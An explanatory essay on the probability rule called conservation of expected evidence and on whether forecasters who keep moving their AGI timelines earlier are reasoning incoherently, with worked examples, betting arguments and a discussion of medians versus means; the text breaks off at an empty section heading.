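# Conservation of expected evidence and predictable changes in AGI timelines

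## What does conservation of expected evidence say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions vary and no one knows when such a system will arrive, but a fair number of researchers and forecasters publish their guesses. When a company releases a model that does better than people had expected, forecasters often move their AGI dates earlier, and many of them do so again at the next release.

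Critics find this suspicious. They argue that a forecaster who has moved the same way after several releases should have noticed the pattern and gone straight to the earlier date instead of approaching it in steps. Their complaint rests on a theorem of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Under this theorem, the probability a person gives to a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they may give it after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Whether the forecasters have violated the theorem depends on exactly what it rules out.

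A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as 40% for "AGI by 2035". An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. For example, someone might give 15% to AGI by 2029, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2039 and 75% by 2060, and leave the rest for later dates or for never. Their median date is 2039, because they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% come true. Unlike calibration, conservation of expected evidence can be checked without knowing how things turned out, using only the forecaster's own probabilities, including those they would move to in cases that may never arise.

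### The derivation and an example

Let H be the claim "AGI by 2035" and let E be an observation that will either happen or not, say "the next major model is strong". If H is true, it is true together with E or together with not-E. So

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

and, since the probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first,

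P(H) = P(E) P(H|E) + P(not-E) P(H|not-E).

Here P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. A person who follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise beliefs, moves to P(H|E) if they see E and to P(H|not-E) if they don't. So the left-hand side is their credence today, and the right-hand side is the weighted average of the two credences they might hold tomorrow.

Suppose a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2035 is 40%. They think the next model will be strong with probability 0.7, in which case they would go up to 46%, or weak with probability 0.3, in which case they would drop to 26%. The average is

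0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 26% = 32.2% + 7.8% = 40%.

This forecaster's expectations are consistent. A rise of 6 points is more likely than a fall of 14 points, but the two cancel in expectation because 0.7 × 6 and 0.3 × 14 both equal 4.2. The size of each change depends on how much the probability of the observation differs between worlds where AGI comes by 2035 and worlds where it does not. These numbers imply that the forecaster expects a strong model with probability 80.5% if AGI comes by 2035 and 63% if it does not. A strong model is only slight evidence for AGI by 2035, since it is only slightly more likely in that case. A weak model is stronger evidence against it, since a weak model is nearly twice as likely if AGI does not come by then (37% against 19.5%).

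Now take a second forecaster, also at 40%, who would also go to 46% after a strong model but would stay at 40% after a weak one. The average of their later credences is

0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 40% = 44.2%.

If they stand by those reactions, 40% was too low and they should already be at 44.2%. If they decide 40% was right, a weak model has to lower their estimate. Keeping all the numbers is inconsistent, but it is an easy mistake to make because a disappointing release, unlike a strong one, doesn't feel like news.

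It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of updating in advance on the typical outcome, instead of averaging over all outcomes. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. The reader starts with a hump-shaped distribution over the bias, centred on one half, and is asked what distribution to expect after two tosses. Many people reason that the expected result is one head and one tail, so the hump should become narrower. According to the post, most of its author's fellow Bayesians got the question wrong, as did two chatbots of the time. The right procedure is to work out the distribution after two heads, after two tails and after one of each, then average the three with weights 3/10, 3/10 and 4/10. This gives exactly the starting distribution. A forecaster makes the same mistake by reasoning,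 "I expect a strong model, a strong model would take me to 46%, so I should go to 46% now."

The post credits Erik-Jan van Kesteren with the point that "average" would be a better word than "expected", since an average need not resemble any of the cases that go into it. In the AGI example, the average later credence is 40%, but the forecaster doesn't end up at 40% in any outcome.

### More outcomes and more releases

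Releases can come in more than two grades, and the rule covers any number of them. If exactly one observation on a list will occur, today's credence is the sum of each observation's probability times the credence that would follow it. The first forecaster might split the strong case into a very strong model, which has probability 0.3 and would take them to 54%, and a fairly strong one, which has probability 0.4 and would leave them at 40%. The weak case, with probability 0.3, would still take them to 26%. Then 0.3 × 54% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 26% is again 40%, and the two strong cases together still average 46%. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that the equality holds however far ahead one looks, whether to the next observation, the next hundred or the next hundred billion.

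A run of updates in one direction is also consistent with the theorem. Metodiev and colleagues describe an analyst who gives even odds to two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to about 84%. The analyst now expects a sixth head with probability 0.80, which would raise the hypothesis to about 90%, and a tail with probability 0.20, which would lower it to about 60%. The likely gain of 6 percentage points balances the unlikely loss of 24, so the expected change is zero, as the theorem requires, even though another update in the same direction is likely.

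If the equality holds at each step, the forecaster's credences form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. After a strong model the first forecaster is at 46%, so their expected credence after the next release must also be 46%. For example, they might give a second strong model a probability of 0.8 and expect to move to 50% if the model is strong and 30% if it is weak. If the first model had been weak, their expected credence after the second release would have to be 26%. Today, before either release, their expected credence after both is 40%. The mathematician Joseph Doob, whom Metodiev and colleagues quote, described such a sequence as a fair game that people play with nature as they learn.

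Sheffield's MIT probability lecture *Martingales and risk neutral probability* gives a more everyday example. Ivan opens an email from his girlfriend with the subject "some possibly serious news" and puts the chance that she is about to break up with him at 20%. As he reads each line, his estimate moves to 12%, 24%, 38%, and 52% (she has been spending time with a man named Robert), then to 34% (Robert is a visiting consultant on her project), and continues to rise and fall until it reaches 0% at the end. A reader who saw only the lines that produced the three straight rises from 12% to 52% might have accused Ivan of being slow to accept that a breakup was coming, but would have been wrong about the outcome.

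Sheffield warns that, in examples like this, Ivan's numbers form a martingale with respect to Ivan's own probabilities, which may not be well informed. This matters for AGI forecasts because a forecaster with absurd opinions about AI can still satisfy the theorem, as long as those opinions are consistent with each other.

The average must be taken using the forecaster's own probabilities. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die rolls a five with probability 1/5, and a fair die with probability 1/6. If she rolls a five, her credence that the die is loaded rises to about 11.8%, and if she rolls anything else, it falls to about 9.6%. Weighted by her own probabilities for each outcome, these average 10%. But if the die is in fact loaded, fives come up slightly more often than she expects, and her average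 credence after one roll is about 10.06%. Someone who knew the die was loaded could expect this small upward drift, but Alice could not. An observer with better information than a forecaster can sometimes predict which way the forecaster will move, and that alone does not make the forecaster incoherent.

### Where the rule comes from

The name comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk. It opens with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the logic of the trials in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches were thought to hide their nature. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against the accused. Yudkowsky objected that this reasoning is mathematically wrong as well as unjust, because if a good life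 is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence against it. He wrote that "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence", and concluded that one can look for evidence to test a theory but can never plan, on average, to confirm it.

Yudkowsky also noticed that the fault is hard to catch because people hear only one branch of the argument in any single trial. Similarly, we can see how an AGI forecaster responded to the model that came out, but we usually have to guess how they would have responded to a worse one, unless they wrote it down beforehand.

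The mathematics is much older than the essay. Probability textbooks call it the law of total expectation. If you average a quantity within each possible case, then average those results across the cases, you get the overall average. The law applies to credences because a credence is itself an average, of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Statisticians who treat probability as a measure of personal belief interpreted the law as a rule about one's own future opinions. Metodiev and colleagues cite Michael Goldstein's 1983 paper *The Prevision of a Prevision* among the sources for this interpretation ("prevision" is Bruno de Finetti's word for expectation). Dennis Lindley had written in 1972 that "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior", meaning that the belief one reaches after some evidence is the starting point for the next. The Bayesian Spectacles post reverses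 Lindley's line, describing today's prior as the average value one expects tomorrow's posterior to have.

### The betting argument

The traditional argument that a forecaster's possible future credences should average out to their current one uses bets. It treats a credence as a fair price, so a forecaster at 40% is willing to buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035. Suppose this forecaster will go to 46% after a strong model is released and stay at 40% after a weak one. Today a bookmaker buys a ticket from them for 40 cents. After the release, the bookmaker sells an identical ticket back at whatever price the forecaster then thinks is fair. The two tickets cancel, so neither side has any further stake in when AGI arrives.

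If the model was strong, the forecaster took in 40 cents and paid out 46. If it was weak, they broke even. They gave the strong model a probability of 0.7, so they should have expected the two trades to cost them 4.2 cents on average, which is the gap between their initial probability of 40% and their expected later probability of 44.2%. Each trade still looked fair to them when they made it. If a forecaster instead expects their probability to fall, the bookmaker sells first and buys later.

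One more bet turns the average loss into a certain one. Today the bookmaker also sells the forecaster a ticket that pays 6 cents if the model is strong, for its fair price of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 cents. If the model is strong, the 6 cents cover the loss on the first pair of trades, so the forecaster loses 4.2 cents overall, the same as if the model is weak. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the best-known version with bets at different times to David Lewis, whose argument Paul Teller first reported in 1973.

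Philosophers disagree about how much this argument proves. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, called it fallacious when used to show that a rational person must always defer to their own later opinions. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, answered that the classic arguments contain no formal mistake, and that the one for updating by Bayes' rule survives even a stricter definition of a Dutch book. The more important limit here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that the bookmaker can guarantee a profit only against someone who has settled in advance how they will depart from Bayes' rule. The bookmaker has no such guarantee against a forecaster who has never decided how a weak model would change their credence. Anyone can also decline to bet. The bets are best taken as a way to expose a conflict among the forecaster's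 opinions and measure its size in cents.

Goldstein's lecture slides, *Temporal coherence*, reach the same conclusion from a weaker premise, that if you know you will not prefer option B to option A tomorrow, you should not strictly prefer B today. Following de Finetti, Goldstein defines a person's expectation as the number they would name if they faced a penalty equal to the squared difference between that number and the true value. The forecaster who is at 40% but expects to be at 44.2% on average should think today that subtracting 4.2 points from their later number, whatever it turns out to be, would reduce the penalty on average. But they know that when they reach that later number, they will prefer to leave it unchanged. The conflict disappears only if the average later number equals the present one. Goldstein does not claim that rationality requires the premise. He calls it a weak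 principle that will often seem reasonable, which seems about right.

### What the rule assumes

The forecaster must have a complete list of possible observations, and its items must not overlap. For example, suppose a forecaster will learn either that a new model is good at mathematics or that it is good at programming, and it may be good at both. Learning either one raises their credence that it is good at both, so they know in advance that this credence will rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Dmitri Gallow with showing that in such cases a bookmaker can exploit even someone who follows Bayes' rule faithfully. Incomplete lists are a more common problem. A forecaster who has thought about strong and weak models may then encounter a kind of system they had not considered, or read an argument that changes how they see the whole question.

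They also have to update by Bayes' rule when the evidence actually arrives, not only when they imagine it. P(H|E) is a person's judgment today about a hypothetical case. Goldstein compares it to the price of a bet that the parties call off if E does not happen, and insists that it differs from the belief the person will hold after seeing E. Under his milder premise, the two may have different values, but the person must expect the difference to average zero. Their own thinking can therefore surprise them, as long as they don't expect the surprises to lean one way. Metodiev and colleagues assume that a person's belief after any event is the one Bayes' rule gives, and prove that no other set of later beliefs will average out correctly for every event, apart from differences that have probability zero. Because Bayes' rule is one of the premises, the proof shows that the theorem and the rule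 fit each other uniquely, but gives no independent reason to accept either.

Finally, the forecaster must not forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats William Talbott's example of a woman who had spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. A year from now she will have forgotten, and will judge only from how often she eats spaghetti, which is about one night in ten. She can foresee that her credence will drop from 99% to about 10%, but she would be foolish to lower it today. The Reflection principle, which Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* sums up as treating one's future self as an expert, would require her to lower it now.

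## Can a coherent forecaster know which way they will move?

In April 2022, fifteen years after his essay on conservation of expected evidence, Yudkowsky applied the idea to AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit probabilities for future events and which publishes a combined forecast for each question. The combined forecast had just brought the date for a weak form of AGI about five years closer. Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better Bayesian makes the same move six years before others do, so that their own beliefs can follow a "random epistemic walk", and spends their life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus would produce a saner forecast if it were asked to predict what its forecast would be in three years. In May the date moved by about as much again, and he said he had not updated on the news.

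In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) collected these remarks and complained that Yudkowsky had not published a forecast that anyone could score against Metaculus. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April question had implicitly predicted another shift within three years, and that the May shift confirmed this. Another commenter, artifex, argued that the Metaculus date fluctuates so much that a five-year shortening at some point in the next three years was 80% likely anyway, and that a lengthening was predictable too. Both later happened. A forecaster can know that a forecast will move earlier at some point without knowing which way it will move on average.

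Readers also disagreed about what the April remark claimed. Some took it to be only about AI, meaning that progress in machine learning should not have surprised the Metaculus forecasters as much as it did. Zack M. Davis, another commenter on the post, suggested that Yudkowsky had drawn his conclusions about deep learning in 2016, after the Go program AlphaGo, while Metaculus forecasters reached the same conclusions only after seeing the models of 2022. That is a claim about who read the evidence correctly, which no theorem can settle. Others replied that the remark describes a whole lifetime of updating and says that any sane person's beliefs follow a random walk. The wording supports this second reading. The general claim is correct if a random walk just means a martingale, but wrong if it means that good forecasters cannot tell whether they are more likely to move up or down.

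### Small likely moves and large unlikely ones

A coherent forecaster at 80% can think they will probably be higher next week, as long as they also see a smaller chance of being much lower. Gregory Lewis explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that conservation of expected evidence constrains only the average of the possible future forecasts, which can be skewed. He traces the mistaken view that the forecaster should go higher today to an analogy with share prices. If investors knew that a share would probably rise, they would already have bought it and pushed the price up.

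As an extreme case, suppose someone about to open a newspaper that reports an election result is 99% sure that a certain candidate won. They are also 99% sure that their credence will rise when they read the result. They still have no reason to raise it beforehand, because a 1% chance of losing 99 percentage points exactly offsets a 99% chance of gaining 1.

Questions with a deadline produce the same pattern over many steps. A comment under *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post that looks for momentum in the site's forecasts, imagines someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day and asks whether a 0 will come up within ten days. With n rolls left, the probability is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which starts at about 65%. As long as no 0 appears, it falls to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%. Every morning the forecaster is 90% sure of being lower by the evening, and every morning the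 average works out. On the first day it is

0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 65.1%.

The forecast falls to zero without ever rising about 35% of the time, because that is how often ten rolls in a row all miss. Lewis points out that forecasters who went straight to zero in anticipation of this would be overconfident.

The comment was a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who was puzzled that a Metaculus forecast about a wartime occupation was falling almost every day. He compared it to a share price falling for twenty days in a row, and guessed that old predictions were keeping the average high until new ones slowly replaced them. That can also happen, because a crowd forecast mixes people who have updated their predictions with people who haven't. But a forecast with a deadline would tend to fall even if everyone kept their predictions up to date.

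Even share prices can behave like this. Another comment describes a company trading at $100 a share when a buyer offers $200. The price jumps to about $170, then rises slowly towards $200 as the deal gets closer, or drops back to about $100 if the deal collapses. Ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk, $170 corresponds to a 70% chance of completion. Shareholders can usually expect a small gain on a given day, but the profit isn't risk-free, because they might also lose $70 or more overnight.

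Lewis thinks skew is common even without a deadline. He imagines that it is January 2022, a few months before the vote, and that he gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. He would expect to learn more by polling day and, because he thinks Macron will probably win, would expect the next piece of news to favour Macron. Good news might raise his forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, changes that average to zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. He generalises that "your current credence governs the bias in its expected future updates". Someone above 50% should usually think their forecast is more likely to rise than fall, and the reverse holds below 50%.

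This is a good rule of thumb but not a theorem, and Lewis qualifies it with "all else equal". A forecaster at 60% might see a 30% chance of news that would take them to 95% and a 70% chance of dropping to 45%. Their expected credence is still 60%, but their credence will probably fall. A weaker result holds in general. Averaged over all the worlds where H is true, the forecaster's later credence in H is at least as high as their credence today. The forecaster expects H to be true more often in worlds where their later credence is high, so those worlds count for more in that average.

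Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, gives an example in which a coherent forecaster's credence will probably rise. A traveller in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, and they can't judge its size from a distance. Their credence that they will die is therefore 8%. With probability 0.8 they will pass the first mile without seeing the sign and go up to 10%, and with probability 0.2 they will see it and drop to zero. So they expect to become more worried about dying, even though they think they will survive. Averaged over only the worlds where they survive, their credence after a mile is about 7.8%, slightly less than 8%, as the general result requires. In the same way, someone who thinks AGI is likely within a few decades, and that it would bring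 a small risk of catastrophe, may expect their fear to grow for years before it fades. If the traveller could hear early on how big the waterfall was, the rise would be less predictable.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive by 2035 only if each of the next four major releases keeps up the present pace. They give each release an 80% chance of doing so, provided the earlier ones did, and they give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance if all four succeed. Their credence today is 0.8⁴ × 50%, or 20.5%. As the releases keep pace, it rises to 25.6%, 32%, 40% and 50%, but the first release to fall short would take it to zero. Each rise is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, and there is a 41% chance of all four. A coherent forecaster could therefore shorten their timeline four times in a row, each time in the direction they had expected.

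If Metaculus moves towards the onlooker's view, that is only weak evidence that the onlooker was right to hold it earlier. Lewis illustrates this with ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% and an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd drifts up towards the forecaster, who seems to have been ahead of it. But the crowd gets the better Brier score, which adds up squared errors so that lower is better. It scores 0.180 against the forecaster's 0.196, because being nearly certain about the tenth event adds more error than the extra confidence removes on the other nine. Showing that the earlier view was right requires scored forecasts, which Jotto999 was asking for.

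### Other mistakes with the rule

In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Abram Demski (2019) lists first the belief that one can't predict the direction of an update. He grants that this is often roughly true, and exactly true when someone starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way. His counterexample is a universal law that a single exception would refute. Someone who is 95% sure of such a law should be at least 95% sure that their next observation will raise their credence slightly, because if the law is true they will never see an exception.

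Demski also disputes the saying that "yes" requires the possibility of "no", which suggests that a test is uninformative if it can give only one answer. He sometimes asks himself whether he is dreaming, looks around carefully, and concludes that he is awake. He almost never manages this check in a dream, so it almost never leads him to conclude that he is asleep. He still considers it good evidence that he is awake, because he almost always is when he completes it. Conservation of expected evidence balances the update from making an observation against the update from not making it, and the alternative to "yes" may be no answer at all.

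This matters for AGI forecasts because a company might announce that its models now do most of its research, but no company announces each week that they still don't. If the announcement would shorten a forecaster's timeline, every week without it must lengthen the timeline a little. A forecaster who reacts only to announcements will drift towards earlier dates because they ignore the weeks without one, like the forecaster in the earlier example who would have stayed at 40% after a weak model.

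Demski once believed that he should ignore the arguments of anyone who had started from the conclusion and gone looking for support. He now thinks this throws away information. It would mean ignoring a valid mathematical proof because its author had only tried to prove the theorem, never to refute it. The better response is to estimate how convincing a case selected this way would probably look, then update on how much the actual case differs from that. For example, a company chooses what to show in a launch demonstration, so impressive results are to be expected, and a demonstration that is merely impressive may even count slightly against the model.

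Demski also argues that people shouldn't discount every conclusion they reach just because people who trust their own arguments are often wrong. They have to condition on the details of their reasoning as well as on the broad category it falls into. By the same logic, the fact that AGI forecasters have often had to move their timelines earlier is relevant to one's own forecast, but it is one consideration among many. He is less sure of his advice about conversation, which is that people under pressure to say a particular thing needn't fall silent, and that a person who can't state their reasons may still have good ones.

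Yudkowsky has described an experience that seems to violate the rule. After learning more about a subject, he has sometimes felt he should have foreseen that "almost any specific fact would move my opinions in that same direction". *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* finds this hard to reconcile with his 2007 essay. The two are consistent if he was admitting that his starting credence was wrong. He noticed the error afterwards, but he could have used the rule to catch it beforehand by working through his possible reactions.

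The rule holds only for probabilities, not for odds or their logarithms, which forecasters often use because evidence combines more neatly that way. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* shows this for log-odds. The same is true of odds. The forecaster at 40% who would move to 46% with probability 0.7 or to 26% with probability 0.3 has odds of 0.67 to 1 today and expects odds of 0.70 to 1 on average, without being inconsistent.

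### How far a credence can expect to travel

So a coherent forecaster can often say which way they will probably move. They can't expect to go very far. Let p be their credence in H today and let q be some higher number, and consider every possible future in which their credence reaches q or more at some point. When it first gets there, they think H is at least q likely. By their present reckoning, then, H is true in at least a fraction q of those futures. If r is the probability of reaching q at all, the probability that they reach q and H is true is at least r × q. This can't be larger than the probability that H is true, which is p. Therefore r × q ≤ p, or

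r ≤ p/q.

A forecaster who gives 10% to AGI by 2035 should think it at most 20% likely that they will ever give it 50%. They should see at most a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. The forecaster who was waiting for four releases is at the limit, since 20.5% divided by 50% is 41%, the chance that all four keep pace.

Most people fall below the limit, because disappointing news rarely lowers their probability to zero. Someone who is at 10% now and expects to be at either 50% or 5% next year can give only a one-in-nine chance to reaching 50%.

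A forecaster who has gone from 10% to 50% must therefore either have seen developments that they should have thought at most 20% likely or have started too low. One case proves little, because things with a 20% chance happen often. A large group of forecasters who all made the same move is harder to interpret, because they were all watching the same releases.

The bound also limits falls in credence when applied to the claim that H is false. Someone who is 99% sure of AGI by 2035 gives a 1% chance that it won't happen by then, so they should give at most a 2% chance that they will ever drop to 50%. But a small credence can be very likely to fall. A forecaster at 10% can be 60% sure of falling to 5%, provided their credence averages 17.5% in the other cases.

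Repeated swings are even more constrained. A forecaster at 20% can assign at most a 2/3 chance to ever reaching 30%. From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most 7/8, since the probability that H is false would have to rise from 70% to 80%. One full swing up and back therefore has at most a 7/12 chance, and ten in a row have less than a 0.5% chance. Yet some people who think a lot about AI report that their views go back and forth from day to day. Anyone who expects to alternate between 20% and 30% all year doesn't have a coherent credence on either kind of day. Grace has suggested that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once. If so, each number reflects whichever evidence is salient at the time, and a figure in between probably better represents what the person believes.

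All of this assumes that a forecaster's current credence equals the average of the credences they expect to have later, and there is a serious argument that a rational person's sometimes needn't. In *Rational Polarization*, forthcoming in *The Philosophical Review*, Kevin Dorst considers ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence to which the rational response is not obvious. He assumes that rational updates obey the value of evidence, roughly the principle that free information should not be expected to make one's decisions worse. Given this, he proves that people can rationally foresee their own opinions shifting in one direction if and only if the evidence is ambiguous. Much of the evidence about AGI does look ambiguous, but a forecaster who used Dorst's result to defend a predictable shift towards earlier dates would have to show that the ambiguity pushes in that direction, not just that the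 subject is confusing.

### Should a release exactly on trend shorten a timeline?

A single observation has a limit of its own. The probability of H given E is P(H and E)/P(E), and P(H and E) can't be larger than P(H). So

P(H|E) ≤ P(H)/P(E).

If a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by 2035 and thinks a strong release is 80% likely, the release can raise their forecast to at most 25%. It can reach 25% only if they thought AGI by 2035 was impossible without the release. If their forecast is 40% after the release, either they should have given what they saw a probability of at most 50%, or the original 20% was wrong.

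They may have seen something more specific than what they predicted. "A strong model" could have been 80% likely while "a model that is strong in this particular way" was only 30% likely, and then the jump to 40% is allowed. If no such detail surprised them, they should admit that the earlier number was a mistake, because keeping the new number low for consistency would preserve the error.

This helps with an argument that follows many model releases. Some people say a better model must shorten timelines, because each success makes the whole run of successes more likely. For example, if a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the chance of three heads in a row is 51.2% before the first toss and 64% after that toss lands heads. Others say a model exactly on trend changes nothing, because everyone expected it.

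Each side describes different prior expectations. An on-trend release raises the credence in AGI by 2035 if it is more likely in worlds where AGI comes by then than in worlds where it doesn't, and that depends on what else might have happened. The three forecasters in the table below are all coherent, and all start at 40%.

| What the forecaster expected | Above trend | On trend | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
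| Good and bad surprises equally likely | 20% likely, moves to 60% | 60% likely, stays at 40% | 20% likely, moves to 20% |
| No real chance of beating the trend | – | 80% likely, moves to 45% | 20% likely, moves to 20% |
| Some chance of a breakthrough | 20% likely, moves to 70% | 70% likely, moves to 35% | 10% likely, moves to 15% |

The coin argument applies to the forecaster in the middle row, who was worried that progress might stall and has now seen it continue. For the forecaster in the bottom row, the same release is mildly disappointing because the breakthrough didn't come. A release that any of these forecasters was nearly sure of can't change their credence much. If they thought it was 95% likely, it could raise a credence of 40% to no more than about 42%. A forecaster who says that each release was about what they expected, but whose credence jumps after each one, is probably wrong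 about how firmly they expected it.

Commenters on Jotto999's post had a disagreement of this kind about Gato, a 2022 model that handled both language and games in a single system, as the Metaculus question on weak AGI required. David Johnston, who was forecasting on that question, moved his date from 2034 to 2026. He had thought it quite possible that nobody would bother to combine those abilities until long after it became feasible, and Gato's release removed that doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, thought Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. In terms of the bound, Johnston had given Gato a fairly low P(E), while Kokotajlo thought it deserved a high one. Either view can be coherent, and the choice between them depends on how likely it looked before May 2022 that a laboratory would build such a system.

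## Should the expected date of AGI stay the same on average?

Most published AGI forecasts give a date, usually a median. Conservation of expected evidence is a rule about probabilities, so a critic has to check whether it applies to that kind of date before using it against a forecaster whose date keeps moving. The rule usually holds for a mean date, but it doesn't hold for a median.

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, study how a forecast of a future quantity, such as demand for a holiday gift, should change as the day approaches. They show that in an ideal forecast, the probability that the quantity ends up below a fixed threshold is a martingale, meaning it should stay the same on average. If the quantity is AGI's arrival date and the threshold is the end of 2035, this probability is the credence in AGI by 2035. The forecast's mean is also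 a martingale, so the mean arrival date (the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability) should stay the same on average.

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of AGI by a deadline only if the deadline stays fixed. The deadline for "AGI within ten years" moves every day, so a credence in it can change predictably. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2040 would give "AGI within ten years" a probability of 0 in 2027 and 1 in 2031.

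The law of iterated expectation also requires the mean to be finite (*A Law of Iterated Expectation Primer for Causal Inference*, 2026). This condition can fail for AGI, because anyone who gives even a 1% chance to AGI never arriving has no finite mean date.

### A median that can only move earlier

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive either in 2032 (credence 45%) or in 2060 (55%). Their median is 2060, because the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 50% until then. Their mean is 0.45 × 2032 + 0.55 × 2060 = 2047.4. A laboratory is about to publish a test result, which has a 70% chance of being good. A good result would raise the credence in 2032 to 55%. Otherwise, that credence must fall to 21.7% for the average to stay at 45%.

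| | Today | Good result (0.7) | Bad result (0.3) | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2040 | 45% | 55% | 21.7% | 45% |
| Mean date | 2047.4 | 2044.6 | 2053.9 | 2047.4 |
| Median date | 2060 | 2032 | 2060 | 2040.4 |
| Odds of AGI by 2040 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Log-odds of AGI by 2040 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −1.29 | −0.25 |

The median either moves to 2032 or stays at 2060, so the forecaster expects it to move earlier by 0.7 × 28 = 19.6 years on average, even though their credences are consistent. This happens because the median depends only on where the cumulative probability crosses 50%. A good result adds 10 percentage points to the credence in AGI by 2032, which raises it above 50%. A bad result lowers that credence by more than twice as much, but it was already below 50%, so the median stays at 2060. As before, the odds and log-odds don't stay the same on average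 either.

This forecaster would expect to do worse by naming an earlier year now if they were fined $1 for every year by which their date turned out to be wrong. If they name 2060, they expect to pay 0.45 × 28 = $12.60. If they name 2040, which is roughly the average of their later medians, they expect to pay 0.45 × 8 + 0.55 × 20 = $14.60. A bookmaker can't exploit the expected move either, because the fair price of a bet on AGI by any given year depends on the forecaster's credence, which stays the same on average.

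Economists who model choices using quantiles (the median is the 50% quantile) have the same problem, because the law of iterated expectations does not hold for quantiles, as *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017) notes.

The example has only two possible dates, which exaggerates the effect and makes it run in an unusual direction. Once AGI arrives, the forecaster's median is the actual date, so their final median will on average equal their mean today. In the example, the mean is 12.6 years earlier than the median, so the median must fall by 12.6 years on average. On average, it falls by 19.6 years at the test, then rises by 7 years before AGI arrives.

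Most AGI timelines have a long tail of late dates, which puts the mean later than the median. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, describes Kokotajlo's timeline in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. A coherent forecaster with a timeline of this shape should expect their median to end up later than it is now, on average.

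A forecaster may still think their date for AGI will probably move earlier first. Suppose they give 60% to a fast world, where their median would be 5 years away, and 40% to a slow world, where it would be 60 years away. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant in each world, their median today is about 10 years away. When they find out which world they are in, their median will probably move to 5 years, but it might move to 60, and the average of the two, weighted by probability, is 27 years. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis describes the same pattern for forecasts of skewed quantities, which usually drift towards the most likely outcome and occasionally jump far into the tail.

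Medians are not conserved, but this is a weak defence of forecasters whose medians have become much earlier, because for timelines of the usual shape, the median is expected to move later.

A better defence is that a large change in a median can come from a small change in credence. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, reports that he gave human-level AI by 2040 a 30% chance in 2018 and a 40% chance in early 2020. The group guesses that his medians were about 2070 and 2050. Someone at 30% can coherently give up to a 75% chance that their credence will ever reach 40%, so the 10-point rise needn't have surprised him much. The median moved 20 years because he had spread the remaining probability thinly, at about one percentage point a year or less. For a forecaster who gives 5 points to each year around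 their median, the same rise would move it by only two years.

Forecasters don't always report a median, even when people assume they do. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, examined nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey that asked people what they expected to be earning in four months. A rational forecaster's errors should not be predictable from what they already knew. The answers failed this test when treated as means or medians but passed when treated as modes, so people seemed to be reporting the figure they thought most likely. The Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts of economic growth passed as means but failed as medians and modes. Passing doesn't prove that a forecaster is rational, but anyone who tests a series of AGI dates without knowing whether they are means, medians or modes could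 wrongly conclude that a coherent forecaster is irrational.

### Years in which AGI does not arrive

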